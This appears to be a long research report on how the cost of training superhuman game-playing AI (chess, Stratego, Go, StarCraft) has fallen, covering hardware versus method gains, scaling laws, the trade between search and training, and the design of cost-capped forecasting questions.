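In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, a good processor for under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The software gain amounts to five doublings and the hardware gain to three, so software accounts for about 63% of the total.

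Hippke's own estimate of the split between hardware and methods uses playing strength. With eight times as much computing, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points. An independent rating list puts the gap between the two versions at 379 points, so hardware could have closed half of it. Stockfish's own tests put the gap at 631 points, which reduces hardware's share to 30%. The independent list deserves more weight because tests between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences. All of Hippke's games in this test were also very short, at 30 seconds or less.

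The comparison counts some computing done before the game as an improvement in software. Since version 12, Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network, which was trained on modern computers. The old program doesn't benefit from any such training.

### Splitting the fall in Stratego

Ataraxos's training cost was about 1/500 of DeepNash's, and about 3.4 years separate the two. A 500-fold fall is nine halvings, or one every four to five months. If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, hardware explains a factor of

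2^(3.4 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 2.6

and leaves a factor of about 190 for methods.

That calculation doesn't apply here because Sokota and colleagues priced both runs at 2025 rates, not at the rates of each run's own time. The ratio of their dollar costs still includes a hardware saving, which depends on how much computing each chip offered per dollar in 2025. If a DeepNash "node" was a single TPU chip, it cost about the same to rent as an H100 at $2 an hour. The H100 has about eight times the TPU chip's peak speed, so hardware would then explain a factor of about eight and methods a factor of about 60.

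If a node was a board with four chips, the cost fell about 2,000-fold in total. Cheaper hardware still accounts for a factor of eight, because the board would also have cost four times as much to rent as a single chip.

| Assumption | Total fall | Due to hardware | Left for methods | Halving time for methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | 500 | 2.6 | 190 | 5.4 months |
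| Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | 500 | 4 | 125 | 5.9 months |
| Chips compared at 2025 rents, one chip per node | 500 | 8 | 60 | 6.8 months |
| Chips compared at 2025 rents, four chips per node | 2,000 | 8 | 250 | 5.1 months |

The last two rows rest on better evidence, but the choice of row hardly affects the conclusion that better methods halved the cost about every five to seven months. Ataraxos ended up much stronger than DeepNash, and if it had stopped training at DeepNash's level, the halving time would have been even shorter.

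A better method can save money by using fewer games, doing less arithmetic per game, or running the same arithmetic faster on the same chip. In Stratego, the largest saving came from training Ataraxos on about 1/34 as many games as DeepNash. Ataraxos also learned from about 300 positions per game, compared with 900 to 1,800 for DeepNash. Together, these differences reduced the number of training examples by a factor of 100 to 200.

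Ataraxos may have used more computing per example than DeepNash, though. If each DeepNash node was one chip, computing capacity fell only about 60-fold, so each Ataraxos example took roughly two to three times as much computing. If each node had four chips, each Ataraxos example took somewhat less than a DeepNash example. Sokota and colleagues do not give an operation count for either run, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the networks' arithmetic and how much from the speed of the software.

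The largest saving came from different sources in other games. KataGo saved about as much by searching less per move as by playing fewer games, while the Generals.io agent gained most from its faster simulator.

### Why the split is not clean

Separating hardware from methods properly requires four costs for the same level of play: the old method on old hardware, the new method on old hardware, the old method on new hardware, and the new method on new hardware. The saving from methods can then be worked out in two ways:

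on old hardware: cost of the old method ÷ cost of the new method

on new hardware: cost of the old method ÷ cost of the new method

If the two ratios are equal, the split is clean. They usually differ because people design methods for the computers they have.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment to answer this question. The experiment would measure how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old program running on an old computer, and how much the old program needs to beat the new one running on a modern computer. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program wins with 1% of the old computer's power, but the old program needs 10,000 times the modern computer's power. Software would then have improved by a factor of 100 or 10,000, depending on the level of play.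 Christiano attributes the difference to software that is better adapted to larger computers.

Hippke saw some of this adaptation in tests in 2020. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, can beat programs like Stockfish 8 on modern machines. But at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium, a 1990s desktop processor, it needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach the same strength. On even older machines, the network might not fit in memory.

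Sometimes the old method cannot reach the new level at any realistic price. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core without searching ahead, while older Go programs could not reach that level even on large computing clusters. The commenter gives most of the credit to hardware, because the ideas behind KataGo were fairly old and only became practical once chips could train large networks. Someone who compares the programs on the same computer would give all the credit to methods. Both views are reasonable, since neither the method nor the hardware could have reached this level alone.

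The same problem affects image recognition, even though Hernandez and Brown counted only operations. GoogLeNet's designers arranged its calculations to suit the hardware of the time, so part of the saving depended on chips that could do those calculations quickly.

For Stratego, nobody has published two of the four costs: training Ataraxos on DeepNash's TPUs and training DeepNash on H100s. On the older TPUs, Ataraxos would probably have lost some of its advantage, because Sokota and colleagues wrote its simulator specifically for NVIDIA's GPUs.

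### Why the best successes overstate the usual rate

Stratego gets attention because the cost of training an AI to play it fell so far. Applying the halving time from such a case to another game will usually produce a forecast that is too optimistic. Grace found this bias in measurements of progress on programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Performance improved by 5–15% a year in competitions, where the organisers chose the problems in advance, but surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress. Grace therefore recommends treating many published rates as optimistic.

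People who measure progress may also have an interest in the result. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, the largest such gain they knew of in a related field. The chief executive of a company that sells this software had designed the benchmark and done the analysis. Hernandez and Brown chose their own examples from tasks that had received heavy investment and on which most people agreed progress had been large, so those examples are not a random sample.

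Measuring from one success to the next also leaves out any later years without a cheaper result. SCC cut the cost of training a StarCraft AI by a factor of three to four within about a year of AlphaStar, which looks almost as fast as the decline for Stratego. If nobody has matched SCC for less since 2020, the average halving time from AlphaStar to the end of 2026 is about four years.

Selection can also bias the estimate in the other direction. Another objection under Christiano's post is that chess has a long, smooth record because no single breakthrough solved it, so it may understate how fast methods improve elsewhere. The choice of measure matters just as much for language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of how much their running costs fall each year, ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold.

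For a game chosen in advance, Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months is a safer starting point for methods than the five to seven months from Stratego, though even 16 months may be optimistic. At that rate, the cost of training halves about every ten months if price-performance also doubles every 2.5 years, or every 16 months if hardware rental prices stay level.

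## How much playing strength does a larger training budget buy?

As computing gets cheaper, the same budget buys more training compute. To forecast how much stronger the resulting programs will be, we need to know how playing strength depends on training compute.

On the Elo scale, with draws counted as half a win, a player who leads by d points has an

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A scaling law for a game is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts strength from training compute. In many games the middle part of the curve follows a simple one:

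rating = a + b × log10(training compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of points, b, so raising the budget from $100 to $1,000 buys as much strength as raising it from $1 million to $10 million.

A useful comparison for b is the slope that pure luck would produce. Suppose a program improves only by making random attempts and keeping the best one. If one program makes ten attempts and another makes one, the best of the eleven belongs to the first program 10 times out of 11. The first program therefore scores 91%, which corresponds to a lead of 400 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope of 400 points per tenfold increase as a yardstick for language-model agents.

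### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

The best-known experiments are in Andy Jones's 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On each board size, the agents played almost randomly at first, then improved along a nearly straight line, and levelled off as they approached perfect play. In the rising part, an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games.

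Larger boards shifted the curve to the right. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needed roughly 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. Because this pattern was regular, Jones could predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained networks of many sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated more than 2,000 agents by playing them against each other. In both games, the rating of the best agent for a given amount of compute rose by about 220 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The gains shrank only near perfect play, which they could confirm for Connect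 Four with a program that solves the game.

Neumann and Gros use the same method to calculate a gain of about 520 points for Jones's Hex agents. They don't know why the gain is so much larger in Hex. It could be because of the game itself, or because Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider.

These slopes assume that the developer divides compute well between a larger network and more training. In Connect Four and Pentago, the best network size grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best use of a budget was to stop training well before the agent stopped improving. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had much smaller networks than this trend suggests. If the trend holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros caution that it may not hold, because Go and chess are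 far more complex and DeepMind used a different type of network.

### A test of the forecasts

Most of this work fitted a line to results that were already known. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a line to small training runs and then checked it against larger ones. They used two single-player games, the shooting game Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. Because these games have no opponent, they calculated Elo ratings by running every pair of agents on the same 1,024 levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win.

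| Game | Points per tenfold increase in training compute | Expected score against an agent with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 520 | 95% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 78% |

The formula was fitted to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP. At ten times that amount, its forecasts were off by about 40 points, too high in one game and too low in the other. At 100 times, both forecasts were about 80 points too high. For a cost forecast, an 80-point error means that the agents needed a little over twice as much compute as the formula predicted for the level they reached.

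In Craftax, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute may already have been shrinking. At the network size the formula recommended, the last tenfold increase added about 120 points, compared with the predicted 224.

Ratings were still much easier to predict than the game's own score. In Craftax, a line fitted to the average score didn't even match the small runs well. It is therefore probably harder to predict when an AI will reach a certain score than when it will beat a certain opponent.

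Ataraxos, the Stratego program, is a recent example at a much higher level of play, but it is weaker evidence about training budgets. Sokota and colleagues plot its rating over the training run, but they scheduled the updates to shrink over a full week, so the rating halfway through is not the rating that a run on half the budget would have reached. A version they trained without spreading the work over several GPUs is more informative. It improved in a similar pattern but at a substantially lower rating, although they ran this test only once.

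### Where more compute makes an agent weaker

In Oware and Checkers, agents improved steadily as their networks grew, but beyond a certain size, agents with larger networks were weaker. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) ruled out the explanation that the Oware agents had reached perfect play, because agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

They think the cause is how these games end. Players capture pieces until few remain, so many different games finish in the same small set of positions, which then appear very often in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted the results of these endings better than smaller networks did, but they were worse at openings, which they had learned earlier in training and then partly forgotten. The improvement in endings was worth less than the loss in openings, because even a short search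 usually finds the right move in a simple ending.

The evidence is weaker for Checkers, where the unusual positions are harder to separate from the rest. Go and chess should be less affected, because their games usually end with many more possible arrangements of pieces.

Craftax had a smaller reversal, where a larger network did worse than a smaller one at one point, then moved ahead again with more compute. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon, which gives more reward. The agents didn't need a larger network to replace one skill with another, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law applies to every game.

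### How far small experiments can be trusted

All of these runs were tiny. Zheng and colleagues used at most 10^19 FLOP for one agent, and AlphaStar's training took about 20,000 times as much. The hypothetical agent in the first section took 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP and cost $4,000. At that rate, 10^19 FLOP would cost about $11, though the actual cost was probably higher because small networks use chips less efficiently.

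Small boards also make perfect play look closer than it is on large ones. An agent can play Connect Four perfectly, but nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from perfect play, so their strength could keep rising with larger training budgets for much longer. Jones's factor of seven is also hard to extend to large boards, because small errors compound with each increase in size. Ten more rows and columns would multiply the required compute by about 280 million if the factor is seven, but by about 60 million if it is six.

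Forecasters also can't tell from any of these curves how strong the best humans are. They can use a slope of 220 points to work out how much stronger the next agent will be, but they need a match against people to know whether it will be superhuman.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of full-sized games, in which the ratings of historical chess and Go programs also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. But those programs came out over many years, so better methods contributed to the gains. We can be fairly confident that strength rises with the logarithm of compute over a wide range, but much less confident about the slope for any particular game.

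### Buying strength with search instead of training

A developer can also make a program stronger by letting it search more before each move. Jones measured how this test-time compute trades off against training compute. For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent needed about a fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well, down to a minimum of one search step per move.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on the level of play. Weak agents needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong agents needed about 13 times as much to make up for a 40-fold cut. A factor of roughly 40 was also the most that could be traded efficiently in either direction. Close to perfect play,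 agents needed both search and training, so one could no longer replace the other.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses both studies to support a rough rule that increasing test-time compute tenfold is often worth as much as increasing training compute by a factor of three to ten. Jones's figure implies a factor of about seven.

Chess shows how much search can add to a finished network. Braun tested the network from the 2.5-day training run against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search:

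| Search steps per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Training cost the same in every row, but the ratings differ by almost 1,600 points. The ratings come from matches against a version of Stockfish with limited search, so they are not comparable with human ratings. Each has a margin of error of about 50 points. The gains shrink as the search grows, but even the last tenfold increase added 137 points. Braun estimates that a move with 100,000 steps takes less than five seconds.

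Search added much less in Stratego. Ataraxos gained about 120 Elo points by using about 300 times as much computing per move, so each tenfold increase added only about 50 points. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure for Stratego, because good players must play partly at random, which can make the gap between two players look smaller. Their search is also limited by design, since it imitates a single training update.

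More search can also weaken a program's play. When Sokota and colleagues removed a penalty that keeps the search close to the network's usual play, the program's rating fell to 1,733, about 360 points below its rating with no search. The search had adapted too closely to quirks of the program's own network that its opponents didn't share.

### What a tenfold fall in price buys

Suppose a board-game program costs $10,000 to train and makes 1,000 search steps per move. The price of computing then falls from $2 to $0.20 per GPU-hour. If the developer spends another $10,000, all of it on training, the new program gets ten times as much training compute. At the slopes measured for Connect Four and Hex, it gains 220 to 520 Elo points and should score 78% to 95% against the old one.

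The developer could also spend some of the money on search. In a match of 100 games, with 60 moves per game for the program, it must search 6,000 moves. Even if each move used eight GPUs for five seconds, the match would take 67 GPU-hours and cost about $13. The developer can therefore search 100 times as much and still have $9,987 for training. If search helps as much as it did in Braun's chess program, increasing it from 1,000 to 100,000 steps adds another 326 points.

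| How the developer uses cheaper computing | Training cost | Search steps per move | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training | $10,000 | 1,000 | 220–520 |
| More search | $1,000 | 100,000 | About 330 |
| More of both | $9,987 | 100,000 | About 550–850 |

The table is only an illustration because it combines slopes from different games. It also assumes that the two gains add up, as they do in the formula that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted to Hex. But whatever the exact numbers, searching during one match costs so little compared with training that the time limit restricts it far more than the budget does.

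### Why a training budget needs a limit on play

In this example, increasing search from 1,000 to 100,000 steps improves play as much as multiplying the training budget by about 4 at the Hex slope, or by about 30 at the Connect Four slope. A program trained for $10,000 could therefore use the extra search to match one trained for between $40,000 and $300,000 that searches only 1,000 steps. A $10,000 cap on training is well defined only if the milestone also fixes how much computing the program may use during play.

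Whether a program meets a milestone can depend on how many search steps it runs per move. For example, a KataGo network that cost $18,500 to train is superhuman with 80,000 search steps per move but possibly not with 1,600.

A limit on computing per move also affects which program is worth training. A larger network takes longer to run, so it gets fewer search steps in the same time. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same amount of computing per move, larger networks were stronger only up to a certain size, and that size was smaller when the limit was tighter. If a program has very little time per move, its developer may therefore not benefit from a larger network, even if they can afford to train one.

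Once a program is much stronger than the best humans, further gains in strength hardly affect a milestone. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a rating has no upper limit, while the share of games won against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%. A program rated 400 points above the human champion should score 91% against them, and another 400 points would raise that only to 99%.

Language models can also make up for less training compute with more test-time compute, which weakens rules that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. In an example from MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model with a tenth of the training compute could match a larger model's score on a test of difficult science questions by generating about 14 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text these models produce).

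## How are questions about cost-capped milestones written and settled?

Around 2019, Metaculus AI, a branch of the forecasting website Metaculus, asked when an AI agent would match the best human players of StarCraft II for at most $10,000 of computing on public hardware. The agent had to learn by reinforcement learning (from rewards such as winning) and have no hardcoded knowledge of the game. Parallel used almost the same question as the model example in its AI Forecasting Dictionary. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber created the Dictionary with Metaculus AI users and, according to Parallel, with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

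SCC, the cheapest of AlphaStar's early successors, cost about 40 times the cap and learned only one race on one map. The question's title doesn't define the terms needed to decide whether a cheaper agent would meet the milestone. Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0* defines training compute, but in operations rather than dollars, and has no entry for "superhuman" or "publicly available compute".

Definitions also change over time, so Parallel's *Guidelines* ask question writers to tag each question with the Dictionary's version number to show which definitions apply. The sample StarCraft question on the Dictionary's home page has the wrong tag. It gives version 1.0.4, but the latest release is 0.3.0.

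### What the $10,000 has to cover

A cap in dollars needs a source of prices and a date. Ataraxos's training run, for example, costs $6,100 at one rental price and $13,800 at another. A question that refers to a price list should link to an archived copy, as Parallel recommends for all links, because the list will probably have changed by the time someone settles the question.

The date of the prices affects what the question measures. If the writer fixes prices on the day the question opens, only better methods can bring an agent under the cap, and chips released later have no price. If the question uses prices from the day of training, cheaper hardware also helps, but a rise in rental prices like the one in 2026 can push an agent back over the cap.

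Question writers also have to decide which computing to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven rules for counting cost and compute under laws that apply only to AI models above a certain level of either. Developers who want to avoid such a law have a reason to make their models look cheap, and so does a team that wants credit for meeting a cost-based milestone.

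Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on computing and data for a project, including discarded experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends counting only end-to-end training, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. The Dictionary's definition of training compute is also narrow, excluding tuning, the search for a network design, and other experiments.

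Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent would pass under a rule that counts only the final run, which cost about $2,000. It would fail under a rule that also counts the experiments, which bring the total to about $12,700 at the same hourly price.

The narrow count is more useful for a milestone because it measures what the next team would have to pay. But it should include failed attempts with the final recipe. If a $4,000 run produces a superhuman agent only one time in ten, a team should expect to spend $40,000 to get one.

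The Dictionary counts the computing a system uses to play during training, so its total includes self-play, unlike OpenAI Five's published figure. It doesn't count computing used during testing, so a question writer has to set a separate limit on search during test games.

Cost-capped questions also need a rule for donated computing. OLIVAW and Leela Zero could both have met any cap that counted only payments, so a fair rule would count their computing at market rates. Casper and colleagues allow estimates based on market value, but leave crowdsourced projects to more detailed standards.

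Finally, someone has to verify the cost. The Dictionary treats a technical announcement as credible if it is a peer-reviewed paper, or a preprint or researcher's blog post backed by a demonstration or credible press reports. These could confirm that an agent plays well without showing what it cost. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. For a game, one page would probably be enough to list the chips, the hours, the source of prices, and any human games or existing networks the team used.

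### Human games and pretrained networks

The ban on hardcoded knowledge clearly excludes an agent with hand-written rules, such as TStarBot-X. It is less clear whether it excludes agents that learn from human games. Parallel's advice on writing questions gives "hardcoded knowledge" as an example of an ambiguous term. AlphaStar is a borderline case because all of its league training started from agents that had been trained by supervised learning to imitate human games (DeepMind, 2019).

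Training on human games can replace a lot of computing. On a full-size Generals.io board, an agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general, so it rarely gets a win to learn from. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*, the page about Straka's project, says this is why the first agent was started from human play, using a collection of 347,000 downloaded replays.

Those games took people a lot of time to play, but most accounting rules would count their cost as zero. The Dictionary's measure of an agent's experience excludes the human play used for imitation learning. Casper and colleagues count data that a developer buys, but not data that others release publicly for free, such as Blizzard's StarCraft replays.

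Even a small collection of human games could exceed the cap if a team had to pay for it. The smaller collection that SCC's developers tested had 4,638 games, which would cost about $28,000 if each game lasted 12 minutes and both players earned $15 an hour. A question about the cost of learning StarCraft should therefore either exclude human games or explicitly allow free ones.

When a developer uses an existing network to train a new one, the reported cost can leave out much larger costs. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure did not include the cost of training that model.

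Casper and colleagues would count such a teacher model if it belonged to the same developer, but they exempt models that other developers have released for free. This exemption makes sense for a law, since anyone can already download those models, but it would ruin a record of training costs. If a laboratory released a superhuman StarCraft network, other teams could cheaply train small networks to copy it, and the recorded cost would fall sharply even though learning the game from scratch cost as much as before. To close a similar loophole, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released openly within about six months before the project began.

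One prediction-market question about 2028 is whether an AI will be able to play randomly chosen computer games, without any practice, about as well as an amateur who is also new to them. Traders put the chance at 65%. Programmers are allowed a few days to connect the AI to each game, and there is no limit on training costs.

Suppose a language model that cost $400 million to train, about the record in 2026, turned out to play superhuman StarCraft for 50 cents a game. There are at least three ways to compare it with a $10,000 cap:

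- **Count all of its training.** The agent costs $400 million, or 40,000 times the cap.
- **Count only training for StarCraft.** The agent costs nothing to train and passes easily.
- **Charge StarCraft for its share of the model's use.** If one in a million uses is a StarCraft game, the agent costs $400 and also passes. But this figure depends on how popular the model is for other purposes, which has nothing to do with how hard StarCraft is.

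The whole $400 million should count in a question about the cost of training. The Dictionary has a similar rule for experience: when a system builds on an earlier model, the examples used to train that model are included. The 50 cents still matters to someone who only wants a strong opponent, but a separate question could track the price per game without distorting the record of training costs.

### When is a StarCraft agent superhuman?

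The answer can depend heavily on the rules of the match, as AlphaStar shows. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) analysed an early version's 5–0 win over the professional player MaNa in December 2018. In their second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa 270, so the program seemed to have no advantage in speed.

But many of MaNa's fastest actions only switched back and forth between groups of units, while AlphaStar played fastest in battles. Six times, it averaged more than 500 actions per minute for over five seconds of combat. Korzekwa could not confirm that any professional had exceeded 400–450 in combat, not counting repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its units at once, while people have to move a camera around the map. A version that had to control a camera lost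 to MaNa, although it had only half as much training.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but still dates superhuman play to 2018 in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* disagrees that AI has won at StarCraft, because AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. That result is for the October 2019 version, which used a camera and had stricter limits on its actions. AI therefore passed the human level before the $10,000 question existed if we accept Korzekwa's date, but still hadn't four years later if it has to beat the champions.

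A question writer can avoid this dispute by naming the opponents and setting limits on speed and view. The writer also has to require enough games to make a lucky win unlikely. If two players are equally strong, each has a one in four chance of winning a best-of-three match 2–0, so SCC's two 2–0 wins against professional champions would not be enough.

### When nobody tries

Metaculus also had a StarCraft question with no limit on cost, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019). It had a clear group of opponents and attracted 154 forecasters. It opened in November 2019 and closed on 30 November 2023, and Metaculus settled it as "more than 30 Nov 2023", the latest answer available.

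This is weak evidence that beating a top-ten player was beyond the technology of the time, because few laboratories could afford to try and the one most likely to try had already published its results. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, gave a 45% chance that AlphaStar would reach a predicted level by February 2020 if DeepMind kept working on it, but had lost track of whether DeepMind was still doing so.

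Parallel calls this problem a trivial pathway, where most of the uncertainty comes from something other than what the question was meant to measure. It is one of several failures Parallel described when it published a database of 76 questions about AI progress. Another example from the list is a question about how few training games the best Dota 2 agent of 2020 would need, which depended mostly on whether OpenAI decided to build another agent. Angry Birds is also on the list, and Metaculus still had an open question about it years later, with a median forecast of May 2026.

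A $10,000 cap reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a team would still have to do months of skilled work on a game that may no longer interest researchers.

The $10,000 question could also fail in other ways on Parallel's list. If an agent won only through inhuman speed, the result would be a spurious resolution, which satisfies the wording but not the intention. The cap may also be badly chosen. Parallel considered another version that required matching AlphaStar's strength by the end of 2020. AlphaStar had cost about $4.3 million to replicate in 2019, so the cost would have had to fall 430-fold in about a year, and a confident "no" would have told us very little about the rate of progress.

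Parallel's *Open Problems* suggests getting around a badly chosen cap by treating such numbers as variables that the writer can change. A StarCraft question could then have caps of $1 million, $100,000 and $10,000 with otherwise identical rules. The dates when agents met each cap would show how fast the cost was falling.

Parallel set up a council of volunteer AI experts to deal with trivial pathways by judging whether a feat was possible even if nobody had done it. One question in the database, about a high-school mathematics exam, would resolve positively if experts were 95% sure that a competent laboratory could build a model with the required score. A StarCraft version would resolve positively if a competent team with $10,000 of computing would be at least 95% likely to succeed.

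This works best when the feat is close to something people have already done. Experts could be confident about superhuman Othello because AlphaZero's method had worked in harder board games. They have much less evidence for StarCraft, where even multimillion-dollar agents could not consistently beat the best players. Forecasters would also have to predict the experts' opinions, which may differ from what a real attempt would show.

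### Other ways to write the question

Sempere, in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, has a design with no cap at all. It asks how many times the training compute needed to reach 9 dan in Go, the game's highest rank, will halve by 2026, 2030 or 2035. For a group of machine-learning benchmarks, the same list defines the number of halvings as

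halvings = log2(C1 ÷ C2)

where C1 is the compute needed at the start and C2 is the compute needed later for the same performance. Applied to Go, this gives 5.7 halvings between ELF OpenGo's 27,000 GPU-days and KataGo's 513. Every result adds information, so the answer does not depend on whether a program falls just above or below an arbitrary cap.

Deciding what counts as 9 dan is difficult. Sempere considers using ranks from an online Go server, but the server might close. Another option is to require a program to win half its games against an existing 9-dan program, but it could win them by exploiting a bug, as Wang and colleagues' weak program did against KataGo. As a fallback, Sempere would let judges recognise 9-dan play when they see it, which could easily lead to disputes over a program near the boundary.

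The number of operations also doesn't determine the cost in dollars. Sempere counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 64-bit numbers, so switching to cheaper arithmetic can lower the bill without changing the count. The question leaves out falling chip prices as well, so it measures improvements in methods well but cost only partially.

Another question on the list is how many frames the leading system will need to solve the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games. The frame count measures sample efficiency, which is a poor guide to cost, as the comparison of DQN with Schwarzer and colleagues' program showed.

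*Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* (Haiku, 2025) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, rather than game-playing AI. Its criteria, which also appear in a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, limit technical costs to $100,000 in 2025 dollars. Like the Dictionary's definition, they exclude salaries and earlier experiments, but they count the full market value of the hardware and forbid cloud computing.

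That makes the cap very different from a limit on rental costs. If an H100 with its share of the server costs $30,000, the budget buys three of them. Ataraxos's main training run used 16, worth $480,000, so it would have broken the cap even though the rental cost of its whole training was only about $6,100. Three H100s could have done the same computing in about six weeks, and the rules don't limit training time.

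Haiku wrote the question to find out whether governments could still control AI through the supply of chips, so it makes sense to count what a small group would have to own. For the same reason, the group may start from an open model that someone else trained, as long as that model is not already an AGI. The open model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the question is a poor measure of the cost of training an AGI from scratch.

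The rules also cancel the question if AI first wipes out or disempowers humanity. Otherwise forecasters would have little reason to predict that outcome honestly, since none could collect the reward. The question stood at 5% on Metaculus, with 13 forecasters, and its copy on Manifold stood at 56%. Both groups were small and their forecasts were far apart, so neither figure deserves much weight.

A cap on the value of hardware can also be much tighter than it looks. Another prediction-market question asks whether, by the end of 2027, $10,000 of hardware will be enough to match GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with less than an hour of training. Cottier and colleagues' formula implies that $10,000 of hardware loses only about 37 cents of value in an hour. The traders, who gave it a 16% chance, were therefore betting on whether someone could train a model to match GPT-3 for less than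 a dollar, excluding electricity. The question will be settled using the best available estimates, so nobody has to carry out the training run.

| Question | What the rules fix | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman StarCraft for $10,000 | Strength and training budget | When the cost falls below one level | Nobody may try |
| Beating a top-ten StarCraft player | Opponents | When someone succeeds at any price | Few can afford to try |
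| Halvings for 9-dan Go | Strength | Savings from better methods | Leaves out hardware prices |
| Frames needed for Atari | Score | Sample efficiency | Fewer frames can cost more |
| AGI on cheap hardware | Capability and value of hardware | What a small group could do | Leaves out the cost of the open model |
| GPT-3 in an hour | Capability, value of hardware and time | When the cost falls below one level | Relies on estimates |

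Sempere's Go question comes closest to isolating falling cost, and it would do so better if it counted halvings in dollars as well as operations. KataGo's 19-day network could serve as the fixed standard, since anyone can download it and its training cost about $18,500. A new program would have to match it using the same number of search steps, and also do well against other programs, so that it couldn't win just by exploiting a bug. The program would have to be trained entirely from scratch, and its cost would be calculated by pricing the final run at a published rental rate.

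A first measurement comes from KataGo's third run, which passed the 19-day network after 336 to 392 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the earlier network. That is 0.4 to 0.6 halvings in compute. Repeating that part of the run on H100s at $2 an hour would cost between $2,200 and $3,500, a fall of 2.4 to 3.1 halvings in dollars, so most of the fall since 2019 would come from cheaper hardware. But nobody has published a complete new run since 2020, so newer methods could have made training cheaper without anyone measuring it. An expert panel could estimate those savings, but a funder could get a much better answer by paying for a new run every year or two, at a few thousand dollars each.

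## How are the dates of cost milestones forecast, and how accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasters usually date a cost milestone by extending a trend. They take what the capability costs now, count how many times that cost must halve to reach the cap, and multiply by the halving time:

date = starting date + log2(starting cost ÷ cap) × halving time

A forecast for the $10,000 StarCraft question can start from AlphaStar, which would have cost $3.24 million to replicate at the end of 2019. That is 324 times the cap, so the cost has to halve 8.3 times. If only hardware improves, and price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, this takes almost 21 years, until 2040. If the cost halves every nine months, as the compute needed for image recognition did thanks to better methods, the date is early 2026. If the cost fell as fast as it did for Stratego, halving every four to five months, a $10,000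 agent would have been possible in 2023.

### From uncertain inputs to a spread of dates

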